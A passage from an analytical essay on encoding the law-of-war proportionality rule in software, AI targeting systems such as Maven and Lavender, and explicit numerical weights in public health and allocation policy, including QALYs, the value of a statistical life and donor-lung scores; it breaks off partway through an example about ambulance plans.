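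The advantage of one attack also depends on the rest of the campaign. Suppose enemy tanks can cross a river by either of two bridges, and bombing each bridge would kill three civilians. Destroying one bridge achieves nothing, because the tanks will use the other, but destroying both stops the advance. A model that scores each strike separately would reject both, even though bombing the pair might be lawful. Several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, which would allow the two strikes to be judged together. But the more broadly the "whole" is defined, the weaker the limit on civilian deaths becomes, since almost any strike can look worthwhile if the gain is winning the war.

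Finally, the proportionality rule forbids some attacks but never requires one, so it gives commanders a limit rather than something to maximise. By contrast, a judge applying a bail threshold detains defendants on one side of it and releases those on the other.

The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol states that civilian losses should never be extensive, however great the military advantage, but some military lawyers think that a large enough advantage can justify even very heavy losses. A programmer would have to choose between a fixed ceiling on civilian deaths and one that rises with the value of the target.

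### What the formal models take as given

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed one of the best-known designs, the "ethical governor". This component sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first checks each proposal against constraints that people have written, based on the law of war and the rules for the mission. The robot may fire only if the attack violates no prohibition and some instruction obliges it to fire.

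The governor then looks for the combination of weapon and firing position that would cause the least civilian harm, and blocks the attack if even this harm is too great for the target's importance. In one simulation, based on an incident in Afghanistan, a drone found fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor withheld fire because cemeteries were on its list of protected places.

This design is cautious by default, since the robot fires only if there is a reason to fire and no reason not to. But people decide beforehand how important each kind of target is and how much harm is acceptable for it. The governor applies those decisions and doesn't work out what counts as excessive.

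Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law*, tried to model the comparison itself. They designed their weighting model to support human decision-makers by comparing the expected harm with the expected advantage, and they raise the question of how it fits with the reasonable-commander standard. Two members of that team later took part in a more ambitious design for an autonomous device, which Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, set out as a sequence of modules:

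1. The system lists the possible attacks and discards any aimed at an unlawful target.
2. It predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and their probabilities.
3. It gives each result one score for military advantage and another for the well-being of civilians. These can combine narrower scores, such as one for ground gained.
4. It multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds up the products, which gives an expected score for each side.
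5. It applies tests for proportionality, for the duties in Article 57, for weapons treaties and for the commander's own goals.
6. It ranks the attacks that pass every test by their military advantage.

The proportionality test is a single inequality. If A is the expected advantage and H is the expected harm, an attack passes when:

H ≤ p × A

The coefficient p marks the boundary between acceptable and excessive harm. Zurek and colleagues don't propose a value for it, and no court has set one. They also assume that some mechanism can recognise lawful targets, though they say it may be very hard to tell whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting.

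Zurek and colleagues regard the scores in step 3 as the most controversial part of the design. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, so a simple formula can handle that comparison. It is much less clear whether killing a health worker is worse than killing a farmer, or whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying an occupied hotel. For such cases, they suggest that experts could write a formula or that people could score many examples for a model to learn from, so the values would come from people either way.

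The coefficient p has no definite meaning unless both scores have fixed scales. If annotators gave every target twice as many points for military advantage, the effect would be the same as doubling p. A legal adviser who approved p = 0.1 would then have unknowingly approved a rule twice as permissive.

An invented example shows how the tests work together. Suppose the commander wants to disable an enemy headquarters, and will accept only attacks with an advantage of at least 50:

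| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Advantage ÷ harm | Most harm allowed if p = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb on the headquarters by day | 90 | 9 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Small bomb on the headquarters by night | 80 | 4 | 20 | 9.6 |
| Attack on a supply lorry outside the town | 10 | 0.2 | 50 | 1.2 |

All three attacks are proportionate. If p were 0.08, the large bomb would fail, and if p were 0.04, both bombs would.

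Zurek and colleagues represent the duty to minimise harm with a different test, which requires the attack with the best ratio of advantage to harm. Only the attack on the lorry passes this test, but it falls short of the commander's goal. Because the model applies its tests in parallel and an attack must pass all of them, no attack qualifies. The system would report that no lawful attack can achieve the goal, although the small bomb at night is proportionate and would achieve it.

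Designers could fix this by first ruling out attacks that fall short of the commander's minimum military advantage, then choosing the least harmful of the rest. Article 57 requires commanders to reduce harm while pursuing the advantage they seek. The mistake comes from treating that duty as an instruction to find the target with the best ratio of advantage to harm.

Two attacks can also have the same expected death toll but differ in an important way, as when one is certain to kill five civilians and the other has a 10% chance of killing 50. The model also excludes outcomes too unlikely to count as a reasonable possibility. If the cut-off were 5%, it would exclude a 4% chance of killing 200 people, even though that chance adds eight deaths to the expected toll.

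### The dispute over using numbers at all

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, writing for the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025), warns that AI targeting tools may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning the rule requires. Dorsey accepts that such tools can improve commanders' picture of the battlefield and sometimes help protect civilians.

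Dorsey traces the habit to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores depended on subjective reports and manipulated data, and gave a poor picture of what was happening there. Officials who come to rely on whatever they can measure and disregard the rest make an error that critics named after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time.

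On this account, software might influence a commander's decisions in several ways. An early estimate of 12 deaths can act as an anchor, so the commander adjusts too little when new information arrives. A system that produces targets quickly creates pressure to approve them quickly. And a commander who has seen a calculation may not first ask whether a different weapon or a later hour would spare civilians altogether.

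The obvious reply is that commanders already compare advantage with harm whenever they approve or refuse a strike, but inconsistently. If two officers receive the same estimates and reach opposite decisions, civilians are less safe under one than under the other for no good reason. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli army, complained that the rule gives no exchange rate between military advantage and civilian harm. "As a lawyer, I need numbers to work with," he said. He thought almost any number would serve as a benchmark, because soldiers need instructions they can follow.

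The reply works well for one half of the calculation, the estimate of how many civilians an attack will kill. This is a factual question, and armies can check their estimates against what happened. Few people object to making these estimates more accurate. Dorsey recommends that armies measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike so that they can learn from their errors.

It works less well for p. A model of commanders' decisions might do better than the commanders themselves by being more consistent, as the model that imitated New York's bail judges did. But the bail researchers could show the improvement by counting crimes, and there is no similar count of excessive attacks. If an army sets p too high, a consistent model will repeat the mistake in every strike. Writing p down would let others dispute it only if the army published it, and armies usually keep such figures secret.

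More capable software doesn't remove this difficulty. Dorsey cites studies in which language models missed subtle differences in context, and concludes that they can't replace human judgement. Newer models may well do better, so these studies are weak support for a permanent conclusion. The lack of agreed verdicts is stronger support, because without them nobody can show that a model applies "excessive" correctly.

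### Ranking some harms without a full scale

Lawyers might still agree on parts of the comparison. In the drone example, Provost and Wijenayake ask what should change if the commander learns that six of the people in the house are children under ten at a birthday party. Article 51 treats all civilians alike, and most legal experts take this to mean that every civilian life counts equally. Provost and Wijenayake argue for reading the law in a way that gives harm to a child more weight.

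Part of their evidence comes from interviews with ten current or former members of the Israeli, Canadian, Indian, Dutch and Sri Lankan militaries. Targeting practice varied, but nobody was indifferent to the presence of children. An Israeli military lawyer said that targeted killings had once been subject to "a basic rule that you cannot kill children", though the war in Gaza that began in 2023 changed what the army would accept. Ten volunteers are a small sample, and soldiers from several other countries declined to discuss the subject. A leaked recording of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad in 2007 also suggests the opposite attitude, since the crews blamed the victims for bringing children into a battle.

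The legal argument is that the treaties already protect some civilians more than others. Children under 15 may enter special safety zones, and armies must try to arrange their evacuation from besieged areas. The law also ranks objects, placing a historic bridge above an ordinary one.

Critics fear that giving some lives more weight will lead to giving others less. Provost and Wijenayake answer that extra weight for children does not reduce the protection of adults, and only increases the number of attacks that commanders have to reconsider. That holds as long as the weight given to adults stays the same. If an army kept its overall limit fixed and counted each child as more than one, it could end up accepting more adult deaths in strikes where no children were present.

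Their proposal doesn't need an exact exchange rate. Let a be the number of adult civilians an attack would kill, c the number of children, and w the weight of a child's life relative to an adult's. The total harm is then:

harm = a + w × c

Suppose people agree only that w is at least 1. They can still rank many pairs of attacks, because one attack is at least as bad as another for every such w if it kills at least as many children and at least as many people in total:

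| First attack | Second attack | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adult and 6 children | 7 adults | The first, if w is above 1 |
| 2 adults and 3 children | 4 adults and 1 child | The first, if w is above 1 |
| 3 children | 5 adults | The first if w is above 1.67, the second if it is below |

The result is a partial order. It ranks the first two pairs but cannot rank the third until someone gives w a value. Reisner asked for such a value, wondering whether a dead child counts as much as one dead adult or five.

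A partial order also lets a commander apply a judgment about one case to another. If killing seven adults to reach the leader would be excessive, then killing one adult and six children for the same gain must be excessive too. But a commander who thinks seven adult deaths would be acceptable still has to judge the birthday party separately. The ranking alone can't show where "excessive" begins, and it helps only if the commander knows that the small figures on the infrared screen are children.

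### Casualty limits in practice

Armies have used numerical limits for decades without AI. The American version was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the number was 30, and strikes expected to kill more needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary. In July 2003 the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

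Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, explains that the cut-off was meant to determine who had to judge a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. A strike expected to kill 40 civilians could be legal if it achieved a great deal, and even two expected deaths could make a strike illegal if it achieved almost nothing.

Dorsey worries that people stop treating it that way. If 29 deaths need no special permission, 29 may start to look normal, and planners may try less hard to reduce the number to five. The Iraq figures fit this worry but don't prove it. Commanders might have proposed only the strongest cases, which would also explain why every one was approved. Later, in the campaign against Islamic State, the cut-off varied with the type of target and how built-up the area was, and sometimes it was zero. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018.

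In Gaza, Israel reportedly set limits on civilian deaths that depended on the target's rank. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, an AI system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. According to the officers, the army decided early in the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender marked. For a few senior commanders, they said, it approved strikes expected to kill more than 100 civilians. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, although a check had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

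The army rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. It also said that analysts examine each target independently, that officers assess the military advantage and expected harm of each strike, and that the army doesn't attack when the harm would be excessive.

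If the officers are right, the number replaced part of the legal judgement. A single limit for all junior militants makes sense only if killing any of them brings the same advantage, but under the rule each attack must be judged separately. The 10% error rate has a fairly small effect on the toll. At the limit of 15, each strike would kill 15 bystanders and, one time in ten, a civilian whom the system had mistaken for a militant, which raises the toll from 15 civilians per militant to 15.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 16.8. The error rate matters mostly because a mistaken target is, in law, a failure to distinguish civilians from fighters, and no amount of military advantage can make it lawful to aim at a civilian.

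A limit on civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. A limit of 15, applied to all 37,000 names, would permit 555,000 civilian deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody has suggested that the army intended or caused deaths on that scale. According to a New York Times investigation from December 2024, the army at first also limited the number of civilians its strikes could put at risk to 500 a day, but it removed this limit within days. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and said that its forces had followed the law.

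### Project Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

The Pentagon started Project Maven to speed up targeting, in part by having software pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines information from drones, radar, satellites and text for the people who choose targets. In 2026 the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the system would become a permanent programme across the US military.

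*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack on a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

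The image classifier correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The label couldn't show who was inside or whether they posed a threat, and the commander's decision depended on both.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where the military began using Maven in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, as The Intercept published them:

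| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Even if Maven had helped halve deaths per strike, the total would have risen from 25 to about 30. AI could therefore make strikes more precise without protecting civilians, because one of the project's aims is to find more targets faster.

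The figures don't show that Maven caused any of this. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase. They also make the comparison less clear, because the last nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules.

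No one outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. The death counts are minimums and depend on what people in Somalia were able to report. The data don't include the military advantage of each strike, so they can't show whether any particular attack was disproportionate.

The study itself concludes only that it found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that, but they are also compatible with a small benefit from Maven that the looser rules outweighed. Early versions of the software had detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%, though Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures.

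### The 2026 decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

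Russia argued that existing law already covers AI weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

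Even a binding agreement might not cover most of the systems that armies are known to use. The United Nations defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Maven finds possible targets, but a person carries out the attack, so it falls outside this definition. Lavender would too, whether the officers' account or the army's is correct. The existing rule still applies to these systems, and a commander who relies on them remains responsible for judging whether the harm is excessive.

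## Explicit prices and weights in public allocation

Officials in England publish the most that the health service will normally pay for an extra year of healthy life, and patients, drug companies and economists argue about the figure in public. Armies usually keep a comparable limit secret, the number of civilian deaths they will accept for a given target. The best argument for giving an AI system a stated objective is that officials who refuse to name such a number still make decisions that imply one.

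### What a decision implies about the value of a life

If an agency pays for a programme that costs $5 million for each life it saves, it implicitly values saving a life at $5 million or more. If it also turns down a programme that would have saved lives at $1 million each, it implicitly values saving a life at less than $1 million. These valuations are inconsistent, and the agency could save five times as many people by moving the money from the first programme to the second, whether or not anyone there has ever thought about what a life is worth.

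American spending in the 1990s had much wider gaps. Tammy Tengs, a health policy researcher, described two programmes in a 1997 report for NCPA, a free-market think tank. Screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and treating those who had it cost $182,000 a year and added 769 years of life. If a baby saved by screening lives another 70 years, that is about $16,500 per life. Controlling radioactive emissions at plants that refine phosphorus cost $2.8 million a year and prevented at most one death a decade, or at least $28 million per life.

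Hospitals were not screening about 20% of Black newborns. Tengs calculated that screening them too would cost $45,000 a year and add 192 years of life. The same amount spent at the phosphorus plants added about three days of life.

Tengs, John Graham and others had already collected figures like these for 587 measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

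Tengs and Graham then estimated how many deaths resulted from this spread. They had national data on 185 of the measures, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money first on the measures with the lowest cost per year of life saved would have saved about 1.23 million. They put the difference at 60,200 lives a year, which Graham called "statistical murder".

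That estimate is probably too high. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures among the 185 and found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had never put 79 of them into effect. Tengs told the Senate that the study treated only 20 of all 185 measures as wholly unused. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 of the unimplemented environmental measures as at least partly in force, so its reallocation included money that nobody was spending. Tengs answered that companies might have adopted some of them voluntarily, which seems unlikely for measures that cost millions of dollars per year of life saved. But the mistake doesn't invalidate the whole estimate, because all 139 government regulations in the data, environmental or not, accounted for $4.11 billion of the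 $21.4 billion, and Heinzerling reports that over half of the potential gain was in medicine.

Companies pay for emission controls, so repealing the phosphorus rule would not send $45,000 to a screening clinic.

People who defend both decisions can also say that the programmes differ in more than cost. A phosphorus plant imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and preventing such a death may matter more than preventing a death from an inherited disease. This could justify paying twice as much per life, or perhaps ten times as much. Paying 1,700 times as much is harder to justify, and nobody could question it until someone had worked out the two prices.

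### The price of a healthy year in England

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction of a QALY, based on surveys of how bad people think various health problems are.

Suppose that patients with some disease live four years at a quality of 0.5, and that a new drug would give them five years at 0.7:

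without the drug = 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 QALYs

with the drug = 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 QALYs

If a drug adds 1.5 QALYs per patient and costs the health service an extra £48,000 per patient, the price is £48,000 / 1.5 = £32,000 per QALY.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether this drug is good value for the National Health Service (NHS). For over 20 years its standard limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so the drug would have cost too much. In April 2026 the limit rose to £25,000 to £35,000, and the drug would now fall within it. NICE already recommended 91% of the treatments it assessed, about 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five medicines a year.

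The limit is higher for some patients. For very rare diseases it is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies struggle to develop and test medicines for so few patients. NICE can also accept higher prices where a disease involves large health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. These exceptions are also weights, which people can dispute. They imply that a healthy year for a patient with a very rare disease can be worth up to ten times as much as one for someone else.

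A published limit also makes refusals easier to dispute. In September 2026 NICE declined to recommend lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that almost completely prevents HIV infection, for people at high risk. Collins (2026) objected strongly in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, but could see that the price was too high for a limit of roughly £30,000 per QALY. The American list price is $28,000 a year, and generic manufacturers have promised to supply poorer countries for $40.

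The new threshold came out of a trade deal with the United States. Ministers had taken the power to set it themselves. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from OHE, says this is arguably a decision for elected representatives, but also asks whether the new range was based on any evidence.

The NHS budget is roughly fixed, so money for a new drug comes out of other care. The health department assumes in its assessments that the NHS gains one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) for every £15,000 it spends elsewhere. If that is right, when the NHS pays £30,000 for one QALY from a new drug, other patients lose two.

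Cross, Claxton and Hill used evidence of this kind in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* to estimate that the deal as a whole would divert £44.7 billion by 2036 and lead to 229,000 extra deaths unless the government provided more money. The deal also cut the rebates that drug companies pay and committed the government to doubling the share of national income it spends on new medicines. In reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* points out that the estimate leaves out any health gains from the extra medicines. It then applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

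The complaint about missing benefits is strong. The drug industry's trade body estimates that the higher limit could help 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The comparison with doctors' pay is less damaging, because a pay rise that hospitals must fund from existing budgets does displace care. The government has kept its own assessment of the deal secret, so the public knows the price but not how ministers arrived at it. Both sides want the government to publish the assessment.

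### The value of a statistical life in the United States

American regulators more often count deaths than healthy years, and they value preventing a death by what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $117 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 100,000 × $117 = $11.7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $11.7 million.

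The EPA has used roughly that figure, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). It converts many small risks into a sum that officials can compare with the cost of a filter. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept $11.7 million to die, or that an identified person is worth that much.

In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the most harmful air pollutants. The agency said its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency said it would still estimate the change in emissions while it considered other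 techniques.

False precision is a fair worry about any objective that converts deaths to dollars, but the EPA applied that worry to health benefits and not to costs. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, note that the turbine analysis kept its dollar estimates of what companies would pay, with six lines on their uncertainty. They add that the agency had for decades published ranges and probability distributions alongside its central estimates of health benefits.

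An earlier rule shows how much uncertainty it would take to change a verdict. For the 2024 limit on fine particles, the EPA expected costs of about $590 million in 2032, benefits of over $22 billion and at least 2,000 fewer deaths, as reported by Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. The benefits would have to be overstated about 37 times before the costs exceeded them. Someone who distrusts the $11.7 million can leave it out altogether and divide the cost by the deaths:

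$590 million / 2,000 = $295,000 per death prevented

Anyone who thinks that preventing a death is worth more than $295,000 should favour the limit, even if they ignore the asthma and heart attacks it would prevent. Officials can't make this comparison if they see only a cost in dollars and a quantity of pollution in tons. Robinson warns that leaving benefits out encourages people to think those benefits are zero.

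### Disability, age and who gets the benefit

The most serious objection to QALYs is that they give less value to extending a disabled person's life. Suppose an operation would give either of two patients ten more years. One would live them in full health, and the other has a permanent disability that the surveys rate at 0.7. The operation is worth 10 QALYs for the first patient and 7 for the second. At £30,000 per QALY, that justifies spending up to £300,000 on the healthy patient but only £210,000 on the disabled patient, who may value those years just as much. NICE assesses treatments for whole groups rather than individuals, so in practice the disadvantage falls on drugs that extend the lives of people with disabling conditions. Concern about this helped persuade the US Congress in 2010 to stop Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY limit to decide what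 it covers.

One reply is to count every added year as a full year, regardless of the patient's health, and to use the quality ratings only for treatments that improve health. Both patients' operations would then be worth 10. But this creates a new problem if another operation would both save the disabled patient and cure the disability. If the cure adds its usual 0.3 a year, this operation counts as 13, more than saving the healthy patient, even though each patient gets ten healthy years. If the cure adds nothing, a life-saving drug that leaves people bedridden scores the same as one that leaves them fit.

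The quality ratings can also change without any change in people's health. In 2026 NICE moved to a questionnaire with five possible answers to each question instead of three, and to a new set of ratings. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. Cross and colleagues complain that the change makes new medicines look more beneficial than before. Both could be right, because if the new ratings treat poor health as less bad, extra years in poor health count for more and improving poor health counts for less.

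The two measures also treat age differently. A rule that saves 100 people aged 20, each with 60 years left, is worth the same per life as one that saves 100 people aged 80, each with eight years left, but 7.5 times as much when valued per year of life. The EPA had published an alternative calculation that valued people over 70 at 37% less than everyone else. Because the discount was public, older people could object to it, and after their protests the agency dropped the calculation in 2003.

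Willingness to pay depends on income, since rich people can spend more on safety. Regulators avoid valuing rich people's lives more highly by using one average value for everybody. A more general complaint remains that a total takes no account of who benefits, so a million dollars of benefit to well-off people counts the same as a million to the destitute.

The usual reply to all these complaints is to change the weights. If a year of life for a disabled person or a gain to a poor family counts for too little, officials can make it count for more. Some goals can't be expressed by any set of weights, but most of these complaints are about how large a weight should be.

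### A published score for lungs

The American system for allocating donated lungs uses weights for several goals at once. From 2005 it ranked patients by a score that, like the British liver score, was built on survival with and without a transplant. It looked only one year ahead and counted survival without a transplant twice:

score before rescaling = expected days alive with a transplant − (2 × expected days alive without one)

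Doubling that term favoured the most urgent patients over those who would gain an equal number of days. In March 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the system, replaced this formula with a sum of points:

| Goal | Most points |
|---|---|
| Helping patients likely to die soon without a transplant | 25 |
| Choosing patients likely to survive five years after one | 25 |
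| Giving priority to children | 20 |
| Helping patients who are hard to match because of blood type, height or immune system | 15 |
| Giving priority to people who once donated an organ | 5 |
| Avoiding long and expensive journeys for the lungs | 10 |

To set the weights, the network asked patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the goals two at a time, and worked out from their answers how much they valued each goal. Its lung committee then studied simulations of who would receive lungs under different weights before choosing the final ones.

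Here is how the weights can decide a case. Patient A scores 80% of the maximum for urgency and 50% for survival after the transplant. Patient B scores 40% and 80%. Both are adults and get 10 points for everything else:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency 25, survival 25 | 20 + 12.5 + 10 = 42.5 | 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 |
| Urgency 20, survival 30 | 16 + 15 + 10 = 41 | 8 + 24 + 10 = 42 |

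Moving five points from urgency to survival gives the lungs to B.

Anyone can see from the published table how much each factor counts relative to the others. Being a child adds 20 points, equal to 80% of the range for urgency. The points for easy transport can outweigh a difference in urgency of 40% of that range. A surgeon deciding case by case might make the same trade-offs, but patients would find them much harder to discover.

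In September 2023, about six months after the launch, the network changed the formula to give more points to patients with blood type O, because its monitoring showed that they were receiving transplants less often than patients with other blood types. Type O patients can receive only type O lungs, but those lungs suit almost anyone, so they compete with everyone else for a limited supply.

### Working out the weights behind an existing policy

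Most programmes have no published weights, but researchers can sometimes infer them. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight developed a method for this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*. They start from the fact that a programme can put a family first because the family would gain more from help or because the programme places more value on each unit of that family's gain. Researchers can't tell which reason applies just by looking at who received help.

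The method works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much each household gains from the programme on each outcome, such as spending, health and schooling.
2. Look at the order in which the programme actually ranked the households.
3. Find the weights, on types of household and on outcomes, that would best reproduce this order if the programme were ranking households by weight × gain.

If a ranking gives two families the same priority, but the first would gain 10 units and the second 5, the ranking is consistent with a policy that values each unit gained by the second family twice as much as each unit gained by the first.

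The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families who kept their children in school and took them for health checks. The government chose by lottery which villages would get the programme first, which made the gains measurable. Indigenous households were more likely to get priority, but they also gained so much more than other households that a programme valuing everybody's gains equally would have ranked them higher still. The ranking therefore implied a lower weight on their welfare, even though the programme appeared to favour them.

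These weights fit the ranking, but possibly nobody in the Mexican government held them. Officials ranked families by poverty and probably didn't know which would gain most. This supports writing the objective down, because without a written objective, people who meant to favour indigenous families could end up with a policy that implied the opposite preference and have no way of noticing.

### Asking the public

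Someone still has to choose the weights for a new programme. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimates that malaria nets prevent the death of a young child for about $7,000. It uses published moral weights to compare this with other kinds of good. A government might prefer to ask its citizens how they would weigh these outcomes.

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, did this with a representative sample of 2,068 British adults. A social welfare function combines each person's well-being into one number for the whole population. The survey measured well-being by life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10. British policy appraisals already use this scale, but they typically count a one-point gain the same for everybody.

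Respondents learned that helping someone rise from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units. They then moved a dial between 0 and 100 to say how much a one-point gain was worth at each higher level. To summarise the answers, Layard and Oparina used a standard formula in which U is a person's life satisfaction and α is the exponent that the survey estimates:

value of a small gain ∝ 1 / U^α

If α is 0, a gain counts the same for everyone, which was Jeremy Bentham's view. As α grows, gains to the badly off count for more and more, and at the extreme only the worst-off person matters, a position associated with John Rawls. The estimate from the survey was 0.48. For a person at 2 and a person at 9, this gives:

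value at 2 / value at 9 = (9 / 2)^0.48 ≈ 2.1

A unit of benefit to the badly-off person is therefore worth about twice as much as the same unit to the well-off person. The median answers agree with the formula at both ends of the scale, though they put a higher value on gains in the middle:

| Gain of one point from | Median answer | Formula with α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
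| 4 | 80 | 72 |
| 6 | 69 | 59 |
| 8 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 | 49 | 49 |

Suppose a council can raise either ten people from 2 to 3 or 15 people from 9 to 10. If it simply adds up points, it will help the 15. If it uses the public's weights, it will help the ten, because helping them is worth 10 × 100 = 1,000 and helping the 15 is worth 15 × 49 = 735. If the happier group had 21 people instead, helping them would be worth slightly more than helping the ten, at 21 × 49 = 1,029.

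About 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers gave an α of about −0.1, or almost no concern for inequality. Among those who gave the questions either of the top two ratings for clarity, α was between 0.6 and 0.7, and a gain at level 2 was worth at least two and a half times as much as a gain at level 9. The design may also have pushed answers toward more concern for inequality, because 100 was both the fixed value at level 2 and the top of the dial, so nobody could say that a happier person's gain mattered more.

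The form of the question matters even more. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 British adults to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that might turn out better or worse. Whatever their politics, these participants cared far more about inequality than those in Layard and Oparina's survey. Layard and Oparina compare the results by setting the value of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 at 100. Raising it from 8 to 10 is then worth over 50 in their own survey, but only between 2 and 13 in the other, depending on how the answers are combined. An official using the first set of weights would treat two happy people's gains as outweighing one unhappy person's, while an official using the second would need at least eight happy people, and perhaps 50.

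## What a weighted sum of goals cannot express

The American score for allocating donor lungs adds up points for several goals. Anyone who dislikes its rankings can argue for different weights, but some reasonable choices can't come from any set of weights.

An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Nobody should want a dominated option, so the real disputes are about which undominated option to choose. (Economists call undominated options Pareto optimal.)

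### Three ambulance plans

Suppose a city must choose between three plans for its ambulances, which would bring different benefits to its northern and southern districts. Let w be the weight on the north, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on the south:

| Plan | North | South | Weighted sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 | 0 |
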